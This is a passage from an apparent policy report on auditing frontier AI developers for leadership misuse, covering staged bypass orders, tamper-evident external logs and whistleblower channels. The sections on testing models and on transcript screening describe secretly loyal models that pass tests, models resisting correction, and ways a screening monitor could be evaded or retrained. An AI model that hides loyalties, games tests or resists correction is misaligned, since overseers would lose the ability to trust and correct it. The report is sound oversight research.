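Auditors often do these tests badly. In *Audit Focus* (2025), PCAOB staff reported that they were still finding many deficiencies in tests of journal entries. At firms that audit smaller listed companies, common failures included not checking whether the list of entries was complete and skipping entries that met the auditor's own criteria for possible fraud. The staff did not report how often this happened or whether any fraud went undetected as a result. AS 2401 also acknowledges that collusion can mislead an auditor who has done everything properly, for example when several employees give the same false explanation.

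### Searching an AI developer's records

The same approach could work for access to AI models. The table shows possible counterparts, which are inferred from the accounting tests.

| Financial test | Counterpart at a frontier AI developer | What would need an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Journal entries | Exceptions to access or logging rules, and changes to permissions | An exception with no stated reason, or from someone who rarely grants them |
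| Past estimates | Reasons that people gave for emergency access | An outage that appears in no incident report |
| Unusual transactions | Sessions and computing jobs outside anyone's normal work | A job that belongs to no project and that nobody can describe |
| Approval under company rules | Approvals of requests from leaders | An approver who reports to the person making the request |

Emergency access suits the year-later comparison particularly well. An engineer who opens an emergency account at night has to give a reason quickly, and nobody can check it at the time. Months later, the auditor can see whether any other record shows the emergency happened and whether the engineer's extra permissions ended when the emergency did.

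The auditor should look closely at approvals by subordinates. If a chief executive asks for unlogged access and an assistant approves it, the record contains two names although only the chief executive made the decision. The auditor should compare each approval with the organisation chart on the date of the request and ask for a second approver whom the leader cannot dismiss.

Random sampling is a poor way to find improper exceptions granted to leaders. Suppose a company granted 400 exceptions in a year, 12 of them to leaders or their assistants, and one of the 12 was improper. A random sample of 60 would have an 85 percent chance of missing it (1 − 60/400 = 0.85). Reading all 12 takes less work and is certain to include it.

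Auditors could also ask every system administrator, in private, whether anyone had told them to skip an approval or leave something out of a log. This takes little effort, and an administrator who would never volunteer the information might still answer a direct question truthfully.

Gomez and colleagues see an advantage in testing logging and monitoring in live systems, where an auditor can check whether the logs capture the relevant activity.

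### Obedience in two hospital experiments

In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues published the best-known experiment on irregular orders at work, which took place in an American psychiatric hospital. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, although the label gave a daily maximum of 10 milligrams. Hospital rules did not allow medication on a telephone order, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

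The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient received it. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the dose. In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 said they had not noticed that it was too high, and the others had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe.

The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 of them said they would refuse. Most of this group were students, and they did not face an impatient doctor on the telephone, so the comparison only roughly measures the gap between what nurses say and what they do. It is still a good reason not to let a company show that its controls work with a survey in which staff say they would refuse a bypass order.

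In 1977, Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment under conditions closer to everyday practice. They telephoned 18 nurses, used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, and ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The nurses could consult their colleagues. Only two prepared to give the overdose.

Both samples were small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the compliance rate, calculated from the counts, is 77 to almost 100 percent in the first experiment and 1 to 35 percent in the second. But Rank and Jacobson changed the caller, the drug and the access to colleagues all at once, so their result cannot show which change mattered. JoVE's *Obedience*, a teaching resource, attributes the lower compliance to the opportunity to discuss the decision with others. This is plausible, but nurses who knew the dangers of Valium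 might have refused without talking to anyone.

Recent studies, like those of the 1960s, have found high obedience. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 simulation in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect drug order to 48 children's emergency teams, and 24 followed it. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports a version of Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which an experimenter orders participants to give another person what appear to be increasingly strong electric shocks. In one condition, 36 of 40 participants pressed all ten switches.

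A bypass order to an infrastructure engineer partly resembles both hospital experiments. The engineer may be working alone when an authority figure calls with an urgent request and offers to handle the paperwork, as Dr Smith did. But the engineer also knows the caller and understands the system, like the nurses who refused the Valium order. An auditor therefore cannot apply either experiment's compliance rate to an AI company.

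The experiments are more useful for showing what an auditor should examine. Hofling's nurses said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when a nurse refused, so breaking the rule no longer seemed unusual. An auditor could ask how often executives at an AI developer make informal requests for access, and whether the person on duty at night can reach a colleague who has the authority to refuse.

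### A protocol for staged orders to staff

The protocol below is inferred. It borrows surprise from financial auditing, and the harmless target and the stopping points from Hofling's experiment.

Executives should not know when a test will happen or who will receive the order, because a leader who knew could warn the employee. The independent board committee that appoints the auditor could approve a yearly programme and set the maximum number of tests, and the auditor would choose the dates and the employees. If a founder controls the board, an outside body that appoints the auditor should approve the programme instead. Executives would know that the programme existed and would agree in advance that the auditor could issue orders in their names. Without this agreement, the auditor would be impersonating them, which might be illegal.

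Because the tests are secret, a leader who gave a real bypass order could later claim it was a test. Before each test, the auditor should therefore leave a sealed, dated description of it with the committee's chair and an outside lawyer, and any order without such a description counts as real.

The test works only if the employee believes the order is real. An employee who refuses because they doubt the caller's identity has followed a sensible security rule, but might still obey the actual chief executive. The auditor should use a channel that staff trust and ask afterwards whether the employee suspected a test.

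The test order should target a decoy, such as an isolated account that appears to lead to an unreleased model but connects to nothing. The decoy would have its own dummy logging switch, and all of the company's real logging would stay on, so an employee who complied could do no damage. A lawyer should check the script, which must not ask anyone to break the law.

A test should end when the employee carries out the order, clearly refuses it or shows distress, or when a fixed time limit runs out. Hofling's team allowed ten minutes, but a request for access might need a working day. Their observers also stopped a trial when a nurse began to contact another professional. An audit should let such a conversation continue, because the colleague could persuade the employee either to comply or to refuse.

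The auditor should define the possible results before the first test, for example as follows.

| Result | What the employee does |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines the order, or grants only what the rules allow and keeps the record |
| Escalation | Reports the order to someone the leader does not control |
| Delay | Neither acts nor refuses before the time limit |
| Compliance | Takes the step that would carry out the order, or tells someone else to take it |

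An employee may both refuse and escalate, and the auditor should count both. If the employee tries to carry out the order but a technical control stops them, the auditor should still record compliance and credit the control separately. Delay is harder to interpret because the employee might be stalling on purpose or might just be busy. If 20 tests produced three delays and no compliance, the auditor could report a compliance rate of zero and note that it would be 15 percent if all three employees who delayed would eventually have obeyed.

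Employees also need protection from the test itself. Hofling's nurses had not consented, and learning what they had been willing to do may have damaged their confidence. According to Simply Psychology, a modern ethics committee would probably impose strict conditions on such an experiment. At an AI developer, staff could agree to occasional tests when they receive privileged access. The auditor should explain each test within about half an hour of its end, as Hofling's team did, and the company should promise not to discipline anyone over the result.

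The list of which employees complied and which refused is the most dangerous product of the test, because a leader could use it to decide whom to ask next time and whom to replace. The auditor should keep the names from everyone at the company, including the board, and delete them when the audit is over. Even totals can identify people in a team of five, so the auditor may have to combine results from several teams.

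### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that every employee has the same probability *p* of complying with a staged order. The probability that *n* independent tests produce no compliance is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound on the compliance rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were higher than this, *n* tests would produce at least one compliance more than 95 percent of the time.

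| Tests with no compliance | 95% upper bound on the compliance rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If employees refuse the bypass order in all 20 tests, the auditor still cannot rule out that about 14 percent of employees would obey it. If an employee obeys in one of the 20 tests, the upper bound on that share rises to 21.6 percent.

Even a low rate of compliance may be too high, because a leader needs only one willing person. If the true rate were at the upper bound for 60 clean tests, the chance that at least one of ten employees would comply would be 1 − 0.9513^10, or about 39 percent. At the bound for 20 clean tests, it would be 78 percent. But a leader who approached ten people would also give ten people the chance to report the order.

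The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which is hard to achieve in a small team. An auditor who tests five people four times each has run 20 tests, but someone who refuses once will probably refuse again. If each person always acted the same way, the 20 tests would provide no more information than five, and the upper bound would be 45 percent. Staff also talk to one another, so the first test may change the results of later ones.

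A developer might have only 15 employees who could open an unrecorded session. If each is tested once and none complies, the upper bound on the compliance rate is 18 percent. Testing everyone rules out the possibility that the auditor happened to choose the most careful people, though some might still act differently on another day. An oversight body could combine results from several developers to get a larger sample, but a good average could hide one developer whose employees comply more often.

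Staged orders are therefore better at exposing a weakness than at proving that none exists. If an employee complies with one, the company has a specific problem to fix, but it could not justify a public claim that its staff resist bypass orders on the basis of 20 refusals.

### Why a staged order may not predict a real one

Small changes in a situation can greatly affect obedience. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled data from 21 versions of Milgram's experiment. Of the 740 participants, 43.6 percent obeyed to the end. It found eight factors that influenced obedience, including how directive and legitimate the experimenter was, the distance between experimenter and participant, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey.

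A staged order cannot reproduce all of these realistically. A chief executive may have worked with an engineer for years, may influence the engineer's next promotion, and can repeat a request every day for a month. A leader would also approach the most loyal employee, while an auditor who draws names at random learns about the typical one. The auditor could partly correct for this by testing more of the people who work closely with leaders.

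Other differences could make a test overstate how often employees would obey a real bypass order. The test order has to be harmless and legal, so an employee may see it as a trivial favour and comply, yet refuse to help with something serious. A test could also understate compliance if staff who know about the programme refuse only because they suspect a test. Nobody can say in advance which effect will be larger, so an auditor should not present the measured rate as a forecast.

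Employees' suspicion that a bypass order might be a test could itself be useful. An employee who wanted to refuse a real order could say they had thought it was a test, which is much easier than accusing the chief executive of misconduct. A leader would also have to consider that anyone who received such an order might report it to pass a possible test. This deterrent effect is an inference and its size is unknown, but it would not depend on how accurately the refusal rate was measured.

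### Staged orders to the model

As AI systems take over the work of the engineers who run a company's controls, it matters more whether those systems would refuse an order to bypass the controls. Forethought recommends rules that require AI systems doing AI research to refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty. It also recommends that several independent groups test how well models follow these rules.

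Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If Claude has strong evidence that someone at the company is attempting unauthorised training, it should stop helping and become passive. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. OpenAI's Model Spec, as of late 2025, committed the company to not allowing its models to be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. Because this is a promise about what OpenAI will permit, its value against misuse by leaders depends on who could hold them to it.

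These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave, but an auditor would still have to measure how often the models behave that way. The assessments OpenAI agreed to in November, as announced, would not measure this.

Developers also have a reason to keep this kind of refusal narrow, because a model that readily rejected their instructions might resist a necessary correction or a shutdown. A test should therefore pass a model that declines to take part, and should not require it to obstruct or report anyone.

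The auditor could write pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether the order is legitimate. In one, an administrator asks the model to pause logging on a server for maintenance that the security team has approved. In the other, the chief executive asks for the same pause, without approval, so that a session will leave no record. The auditor would compare how often the model refused each request. A model that refused both would obstruct honest engineers, and the company would probably replace it.

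A model usually cannot verify who is giving it instructions. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, so Claude might refuse an order from "the chief executive" only because it doubted the sender. To test whether Claude would refuse the same order from a sender it trusted, the auditor should repeat the test with the order in the system prompt, where the company's own instructions normally appear. The company should not see the scenarios in advance, because it could train the model to recognise them. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend protecting audit criteria against gaming. A secretly loyal model might still recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

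Auditors can easily test a model thousands of times, but many of the runs may repeat the same information. If the model never complied in 3,000 independent runs, the upper bound on its compliance rate would be 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the auditor instead ran 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the model always gave the same response to the same scenario, the 3,000 runs would provide only as much evidence as 30 independent runs, and the upper bound would be 9.5 percent.

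A person with access can also repeat a request far more often to a model than to an employee. If the model complies 0.1 percent of the time, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. An engineer who received the same improper order 1,000 times would surely tell someone. A model may retain nothing between sessions, so its refusals offer much less protection than an employee's unless the company records and reviews the attempts.

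These results don't apply to a version of the model without refusals, like the one in the invented case, where only the infrastructure lead could still have refused. Before relying on a model test, the auditor has to find out which versions leaders can access and confirm that the tested version is the one in use. If leaders can access a version without refusals, the auditor should report the model check as void for that version and rely on access controls and staff instead. Forethought recommends securing such versions strongly enough to keep out senior executives.

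A valid result can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a refusal test, the conditions would include the exact model, its system prompt and no further training. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to become outdated quickly, and findings about governance to last longer because companies seldom change who may escalate a problem. An auditor might therefore repeat the model test for every new version, but test staff once a year and after any large change in the team that runs the controls.

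## Keeping access records outside leaders' control

If an employee carries out a leader's bypass order, the auditor needs evidence the leader cannot change afterwards. An access record can provide that evidence if a computer creates it automatically and an outside party receives it before anyone at the company can edit it. In this arrangement, called external custody, the company's leaders cannot direct the outside party that stores the records, so they cannot alter, delete or withhold the records.

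### What an access record should contain

The table shows the record that the evening session in the invented case should have produced. Its fields are inferred from what an auditor would need to judge whether a session was authorised.

| Field | Example | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Person or agent | Infrastructure lead, for the chief executive | Who used the model, and on whose behalf |
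| Model version | Unreleased research model, copy of 3 March | Whether this is a model the company has declared |
| Safeguards in force | Refusals removed, output filter off | What the model would agree to do |
| Permissions | Full use, internet access, no usage limit | What the user could do with it |
| Approvers | None | Whether anyone else agreed |
| Time | 19:40 to 00:40 | Which other records to compare |
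| Purpose | "Confidential legal matter" | The explanation given at the time |
| Protected reference to content | Code that matches one encrypted transcript | Whether a transcript produced later is the original |

The first field needs two names when one person acts for another. If an AI agent opens the session, the record should also name the person who set the agent to work. Otherwise a leader could use an agent to run many sessions with only the agent's name on record.

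Software should fill in the model version, safeguards and permissions in each access record by reading the system's settings, because a user could type "standard" even when the settings were not. Only the user can state the purpose, and the user may lie. A false purpose is still useful to an auditor, who can check it months later. If the user cited a legal matter, for example, the auditor can ask whether it existed.

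### From the request to the outside copy

A record is hardest to suppress if the model cannot start without it. The sequence below, which is also inferred, relies on an outside custodian and a gateway, a program that every request to use a model has to pass through.

1. The infrastructure lead asks the gateway for a session.
2. The gateway reads the settings, creates the record and sends it to the custodian.
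3. The custodian adds the record to its log and returns a signed receipt.
4. The receipt unlocks the model's weights, which the company stores in encrypted form, and the session begins.
5. When the session ends, the gateway sends a second record with the closing time and the reference to the transcript.
6. At the next audit, the auditor gets the log from the custodian, sees a session without an approver and asks both people about it.

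The custodian has the record before the model answers its first question. If the chief executive asks the infrastructure lead to keep a session off the record, the lead cannot do so by deleting the entry afterwards. The lead would have to run the model without the gateway, which takes more work and might require help from colleagues.

The company also needs a way to keep working when its connection to the custodian fails. The gateway could store records locally for an hour and send them later. A leader could falsely report an outage, so the custodian should check each reported outage against its own record of when it was online.

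### How a tamper-evident log works

The auditor must also be able to tell whether anyone, including the custodian, has changed the log since its creation. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), by Crosby and Wallach, two computer scientists at Rice University, presents a method for this. They assume that whoever runs the log is completely untrustworthy. They aim to detect tampering, not prevent it, because a dishonest operator can always destroy records in its possession.

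The method relies on hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can find two files with the same hash in any practical amount of time.

In a hash chain, the simplest tamper-evident log, the computer calculates each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

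*C*ᵢ = *H*(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ)

Here *X*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone changes entry 2, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. But a person who controls the whole log can recalculate all of them, and the new chain will look consistent. Only someone who kept one of the old hashes can see the change.

Checking a hash chain is slow because the auditor has to go through every entry between two points. Crosby and Wallach use a Merkle tree instead. The computer hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, covers the whole log.

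This example uses four entries and replaces the real hash function with a toy one so that readers can check the arithmetic. Each entry has a two-digit hash. The toy function combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. Entries 1 and 2 have the hashes 14 and 53, and 3 × 14 + 7 × 53 = 413, so their combined hash is 13.

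Suppose entry 2 records the chief executive's session, and someone later replaces the chief executive's name with an engineer's. The hash of entry 2 changes from 53 to 61.

| Hash | Original log | Altered log |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Entry 2 | 53 | 61 |
| Entry 3 | 31 | 31 |
| Entry 4 | 85 | 85 |
| Entries 1 and 2 combined | 13 | 69 |
| Entries 3 and 4 combined | 88 | 88 |
| Root | 55 | 23 |

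An auditor who kept only the number 55 can tell that the log has changed.

The auditor can also check that a particular entry is in the log without reading the others. To show that entry 3 is there, the operator supplies it with the hash of entry 4 (85) and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2 (13). The auditor hashes entry 3 to get 31, combines 31 with 85 to get 88, and combines 13 with 88 to get 55, which matches the root.

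A similar check shows whether a later log contains an earlier one unchanged. When the log had only two entries, the auditor recorded its root, 13. The log now has four entries, and the operator supplies the combined hash of the two new ones, 88, which the auditor combines with 13. In the original log, the result is 55, which matches the current root, so entries 1 and 2 are unchanged. In the altered log, the operator claims a root of 23, which does not match the auditor's result.

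A forger could beat the toy function by supplying 12 in place of 88, since 3 × 13 + 7 × 12 = 123, which gives 23. With a real hash function, nobody could find such a number in practice.

These proofs stay short as the log grows. In a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that a randomly chosen entry was present, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

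The log is tamper-evident only if somebody checks it. An operator who knows that nobody will check a certain root can alter the entries behind it without being caught. An operator could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator. Crosby and Wallach therefore want the programs that submit entries to pass every root to the auditors immediately, and the auditors to compare the roots they receive. The operator could also publish its roots, for example in a newspaper. The method needs at least one honest auditor.

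### Events that never enter the log

A tamper-evident log provides no evidence about an event that nobody recorded. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that insiders with high-level access may want to act without leaving an entry, and their design depends on the program that submits entries to do so correctly. If the gateway that submits entries sends a false record, the log will preserve it as reliably as a true one.

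Certificate Transparency shows how to give people a reason to create the record. Websites use digital certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and a company that issues certificates could secretly issue a false one. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) points out that it uses the kind of Merkle tree that Crosby and Wallach describe. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject public websites' certificates that lack signed receipts from approved logs, so they won't accept one issued in secret. The gateway applies the same idea to models, whose weights stay locked without a receipt.

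The lock works only if no unencrypted copy of the weights exists elsewhere and nobody has changed the gateway. The second condition may be hard to meet where staff often modify their tools. Three people quoted in a Reuters story in The Indian Express said that OpenAI employees often modified internal tools, such as the sandboxes where researchers test models, and did not always check the changes for security problems. OpenAI replied that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. To detect changes to the gateway, an auditor could compare the hash of the program in use with the hash of the version they last inspected.

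The auditor should also check the log against records that other people control. Suppose the custodian issued 412 receipts for the research cluster in a month, but the cluster's scheduling software started 415 sessions. The company would then have to explain the three extra sessions. Compute accounting would miss a session as small as the chief executive's, but a count of sessions could reveal it. Building-entry records can help in the same way.

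Even complete records of a company's internal systems leave out what its people do elsewhere. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. His lawyer denies any foreign subterfuge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI...* (2026). A court filing alleges that he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, The Indian Express reports. But on a chatbot account tied to his spouse, investigators allegedly found prompts about building an audio recorder, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). A log of staff accounts would include those searches but not the prompts. The engineer was not a leader, but a leader could use a relative's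 account too.

### The rule for American securities firms

American securities law provides a precedent for letting an outsider produce a company's records. Rule 17a-4 governs the records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. For many years, a broker-dealer that kept records electronically had to appoint a third party who could access and download them. The third party filed a written promise to help regulators get the records. If the firm failed to produce a record after reasonable notice, the third party had to do so at the regulators' request.

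This gave regulators a second way to get the records, but it was weaker than external custody. The third party did not have to keep its own copy, and it promised to download records only after receiving the storage medium, so it could have downloaded nothing if the firm had destroyed the medium first.

In 2021, the SEC proposed to stop requiring a third party and have a senior officer of the firm make the promise instead. Firms had complained that the requirement was outdated and exposed them to data leaks. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) describes the objections to the proposal. NCC Group argued that independent access to the records gave firms a clear incentive to cooperate from the start. Another objector, 17a-4, LLC, provided the third-party service to clients, so it had a commercial interest in keeping the rule.

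The SEC compromised by letting each firm choose between an unaffiliated third party and one of its own executives. The executive may appoint up to two employees as substitutes and up to three specialists to help, all of whom must report to the executive directly or indirectly. Using an executive may be convenient for routine inspections, but in an investigation of the executives it would leave the records with the people under suspicion. A standard against leadership misuse should therefore require a third party, as the older rule did, and also require that party to hold a full copy of the records.

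The SEC used to require broker-dealers to store records in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many". It now also allows an ordinary system if it keeps a complete audit trail. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), the trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and must let the firm recreate the original record.

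The SEC made this change partly because some firms ran one system for daily business and another only for regulators. An AI developer would have a similar reason to use one system, since engineers who rely on the access log to investigate faults will notice missing entries, while nobody may look at a log kept only for auditors. But both storage options rely on the honesty of whoever runs the system. Crosby and Wallach's slides make this point about write-once appliances, whose security depends on correct operation.

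The SEC made a further change for cloud storage after cloud companies said they could not promise to produce records that only their customers could decrypt. A cloud company may now promise instead to help regulators reach the records as far as it can and not to obstruct them, provided the broker-dealer can access the records without the cloud company's help. If an AI developer stored its log with a cloud company on these terms, its leaders would still control the files even though they were stored off-site.

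Under its promise, the cloud company must also help the trustee who winds up a failed broker-dealer get the firm's records. A similar provision would be useful in an AI standard because an AI developer may go bankrupt or merge with another company. The standard should require the custodian to keep the records when that happens.

### Who should hold the records

The SEC's rule lets the firm choose the third party. An AI standard would have to be stricter, because a leader could choose a friendly custodian. The table compares four options, and its assessments are inferences.

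| Custodian | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Leaders cannot dismiss it, and the law can let it demand missing records | A government could search the records for its own purposes |
| Auditor | It already has the skills and the right to see the records | It would be checking its own record-keeping, and would have to hand everything over when its term ended |
| Trustee, bound by law to hold the records for others | It can stay in place when auditors and directors change | The company may choose and pay it |
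| Several parties with key shares | No party can open the records alone | Access is slower, and the parties could lose their shares or collude |

Transcripts are the most sensitive part of a record, so the gateway encrypts each one and splits the key into shares for several holders. In a simple version with three holders, any two can rebuild the key, but one share alone reveals nothing about it.

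Suppose the key is the number 7. The gateway picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*. It gives each of the three holders one point on the line, with heights of 11, 15 and 19 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, and then deletes the key. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One holder alone cannot, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real schemes use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

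Suppose any three of five holders can rebuild the key, and a leader has a 10 percent chance of winning over each holder. If these chances are independent, the leader has about a 0.9 percent chance of winning over at least three, compared with 10 percent for a single custodian. The leader has the same small chance of blocking an investigation, since three refusals would leave only two holders, too few to rebuild the key. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because one lawsuit or government could put pressure on several holders at once. The holders should therefore have different sources of income, and some should be in other countries.

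Splitting a key does not stop anyone from deleting the encrypted file, so at least two parties should keep full copies. In a sensible arrangement, a trustee would run the log, and the auditor and the regulator would receive every root. The auditor and the trustee would each store the encrypted transcripts, and five parties would hold the key shares. The auditor could then read the fields of any record immediately but would need three of the five holders to open a transcript. The independent body that appoints the auditor should also appoint the trustee.

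### Why a small random sample is not enough

An auditor with a complete log still has to find the few sessions that involve misuse. Suppose people at a developer open 10,000 privileged sessions in a year and misuse five of them. If the auditor reads a random sample of 500 sessions, each of those five has a 5 percent chance of being included, so the chance of missing all five is about 0.95^5, or 77 percent.

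| Sessions in the sample | Chance of finding at least one of the five |
|---|---|
| 60 | 3% |
| 500 | 23% |
| 2,500 | 76% |
| 4,500 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

A sample of 60 entries was enough to find careless approvals when they affected 5 percent of entries. Here only 0.05 percent of sessions are bad, and the auditor would have to read almost half of all sessions to be 95 percent sure of including a bad one.

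The standard should therefore require auditors to screen every privileged session. Auditors can do part of this screening with simple rules that don't require reading any content. A rule that flags every session without an independent approver would have found the chief executive's session immediately. Other rules could flag all sessions by leaders or their assistants, and all sessions in which someone turned off a safeguard.

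The auditor must also know that the list of privileged sessions is complete. Crosby and Wallach extend their tree so that an entry can be marked, for example as "important", and every branch above it then has the same mark. An auditor who asks for all marked entries receives a proof that the operator left none out. The gateway should set the mark based on the model version and the permissions, because an engineer who set it by hand could leave it off.

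AI can then screen the transcripts. Suppose a screening model flags 80 percent of bad sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones. Among the 10,000 sessions, it would flag about 100 innocent sessions and, on average, 4 of the 5 bad ones. A human reviewer would read about 104 transcripts, roughly a fifth as many as in the random sample. If the model's mistakes were independent, the chance of it missing all five bad sessions would be 0.2^5, or about 0.03 percent.

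The screening model's mistakes may well be correlated. A leader who used the same cover story in all five sessions might get past the model every time. If the company ran the model, a leader could also test cover stories on it beforehand or have someone train it not to flag certain requests. The auditor should therefore choose the model, keep its instructions secret and run it on machines that the company does not control. The auditor should also read a small random sample of unflagged sessions to estimate how much the model misses, although a small sample would reveal only frequent mistakes.

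### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Screening every transcript intrudes on the people who open privileged sessions, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The standard could limit transcript storage to privileged sessions, require the company to tell staff about the storage in advance, and set a date for deletion. Crosby and Wallach's method lets an operator delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else.

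A leader could also use the records to identify critics, for example by searching transcripts for engineers who had asked a model about whistleblower law. Leaders should have no right to search the custodian's copy, and the custodian should log every search by anyone else.

Transcripts may contain trade secrets too, since researchers discuss unpublished methods with the models. The custodian can store a transcript's hash without learning its contents. A very short transcript needs extra protection, because someone could hash likely texts until one matched. The gateway can prevent this by adding a long random number to the transcript before calculating the hash. When an auditor needs to know what a session was about, an AI-written summary may be enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest such summaries for material too sensitive to share directly.

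A custodian would be an attractive target for spies, since its log shows which people can use a developer's most dangerous models and might therefore be worth bribing. Recent incidents at the developers themselves suggest that such data is hard to protect. The Indian Express reports that in July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some of OpenAI's internal systems. In October, the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had gained access to Anthropic's Slack channels. A custodian with a smaller security budget might protect its data less well.

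The custodian could limit the damage from stolen records by recording code numbers instead of names and having another party keep the list that matches them. A thief who stole the key the custodian uses to sign receipts could do more harm, because forged receipts would unlock models without leaving a record. The gateway should therefore require receipts from two custodians with separate keys.

Storage would be cheap. If each record took 2 kilobytes, 50 million records would fill 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on a single processor core in 2009, a rate of about 150 million a day. Staff would cost more. One reviewer spending two hours on each of the 104 flagged transcripts would need about five weeks. The custodians would also have to work day and night, because without them researchers would soon be unable to start privileged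 sessions.

### What AI companies said in 2026

OpenAI has shown that a company can screen internal use on a large scale. Over five months, its monitor checked tens of millions of task records from its internal coding agents, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. None of the real conversations reached the highest level. OpenAI also said that the monitor caught every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as some they had not. This is encouraging, but it compares the monitor only with what employees noticed and chose to report.

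The monitor's highest alert level is for serious misbehaviour by models, such as coherent scheming. Like Apollo's assessment, the monitor could therefore miss an executive who misused an obedient model. OpenAI's own safety and security teams review the alerts, so a report about an executive would first reach people who work for that executive.

Anthropic has described a plan closer to an access log. Its safety roadmap includes a goal to keep comprehensive records of all critical AI development activities and have AI analyse them for insider threats, according to the trade site Blockchain News. A chief executive is an insider, so the goal could include leaders, but this description does not mention them or an outside custodian.

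Anthropic's staff could notice if the company weakened such a goal. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the unredacted roadmap. Anthropic also publishes an archive, *Previous goals* (2026), of goals it has completed or meaningfully changed. In March 2026, the company finished an internal report on how new data-retention policies could improve its safeguards, and sent the report to its leadership.

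None of these statements commits a company to recording its executives' own sessions or letting an outside custodian hold the records. If a developer made that commitment, an auditor could start testing it by asking the custodian for records of the chief executive's sessions from the previous month.

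## Bringing whistleblower reports into the audit

In the invented case, an auditor can learn from an access log who opened the evening session, when they opened it, and that nobody approved it. The log does not show what the session was for, or that the chief executive asked by telephone that no record be kept. The infrastructure lead knows about the call and may know whether the confidential legal matter existed.

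A tip from someone such as an infrastructure lead can supply information missing from the audit's records. A colleague may have heard a leader explain the real purpose of a project, and an engineer who received a spoken order can report it. If a leader moves work to a friend's computers, even an outside custodian will have no record of it, and someone who helped move it may be the only source.

Tips have weaknesses that records do not. People misremember, hold grudges and see only part of what happens. If AI agents did most of the work, there might also be nobody to send a tip.

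### How investigators learn of fraud

In ACFE's survey of workplace fraud, tips first exposed 43 percent of cases, internal audits 15 percent, management reviews 13 percent and external audits only 2 percent. Employees sent 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent, anonymous sources 14 percent and vendors 11 percent. The shares for tip sources add up to more than 100 percent because some cases fell into several categories.

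These figures cover only detected frauds, so they cannot show how often a fraud leads to a tip or how often an external auditor overlooks one. Each investigator reported the largest case they had worked on in the period, and only if they had finished it and were reasonably sure who was responsible. External auditors also look for errors large enough to distort a company's accounts, while the median loss in the survey was only $104,000. Most of the perpetrators were employees or managers, so tips may expose a smaller share of frauds by leaders.

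The survey still gives a good reason to send tips directly to the auditor. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, who at an AI developer may report to the leader the tip is about. After someone discovered a fraud, management heard about it in 64 percent of cases and the external auditor in 9 percent.

### A channel that management does not control

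The channel below is inferred, except that the monthly updates and anonymous reporting resemble duties in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

1. An outside body receives tips by web form, email and telephone. Former staff, contractors, customers and suppliers can use the channel too.
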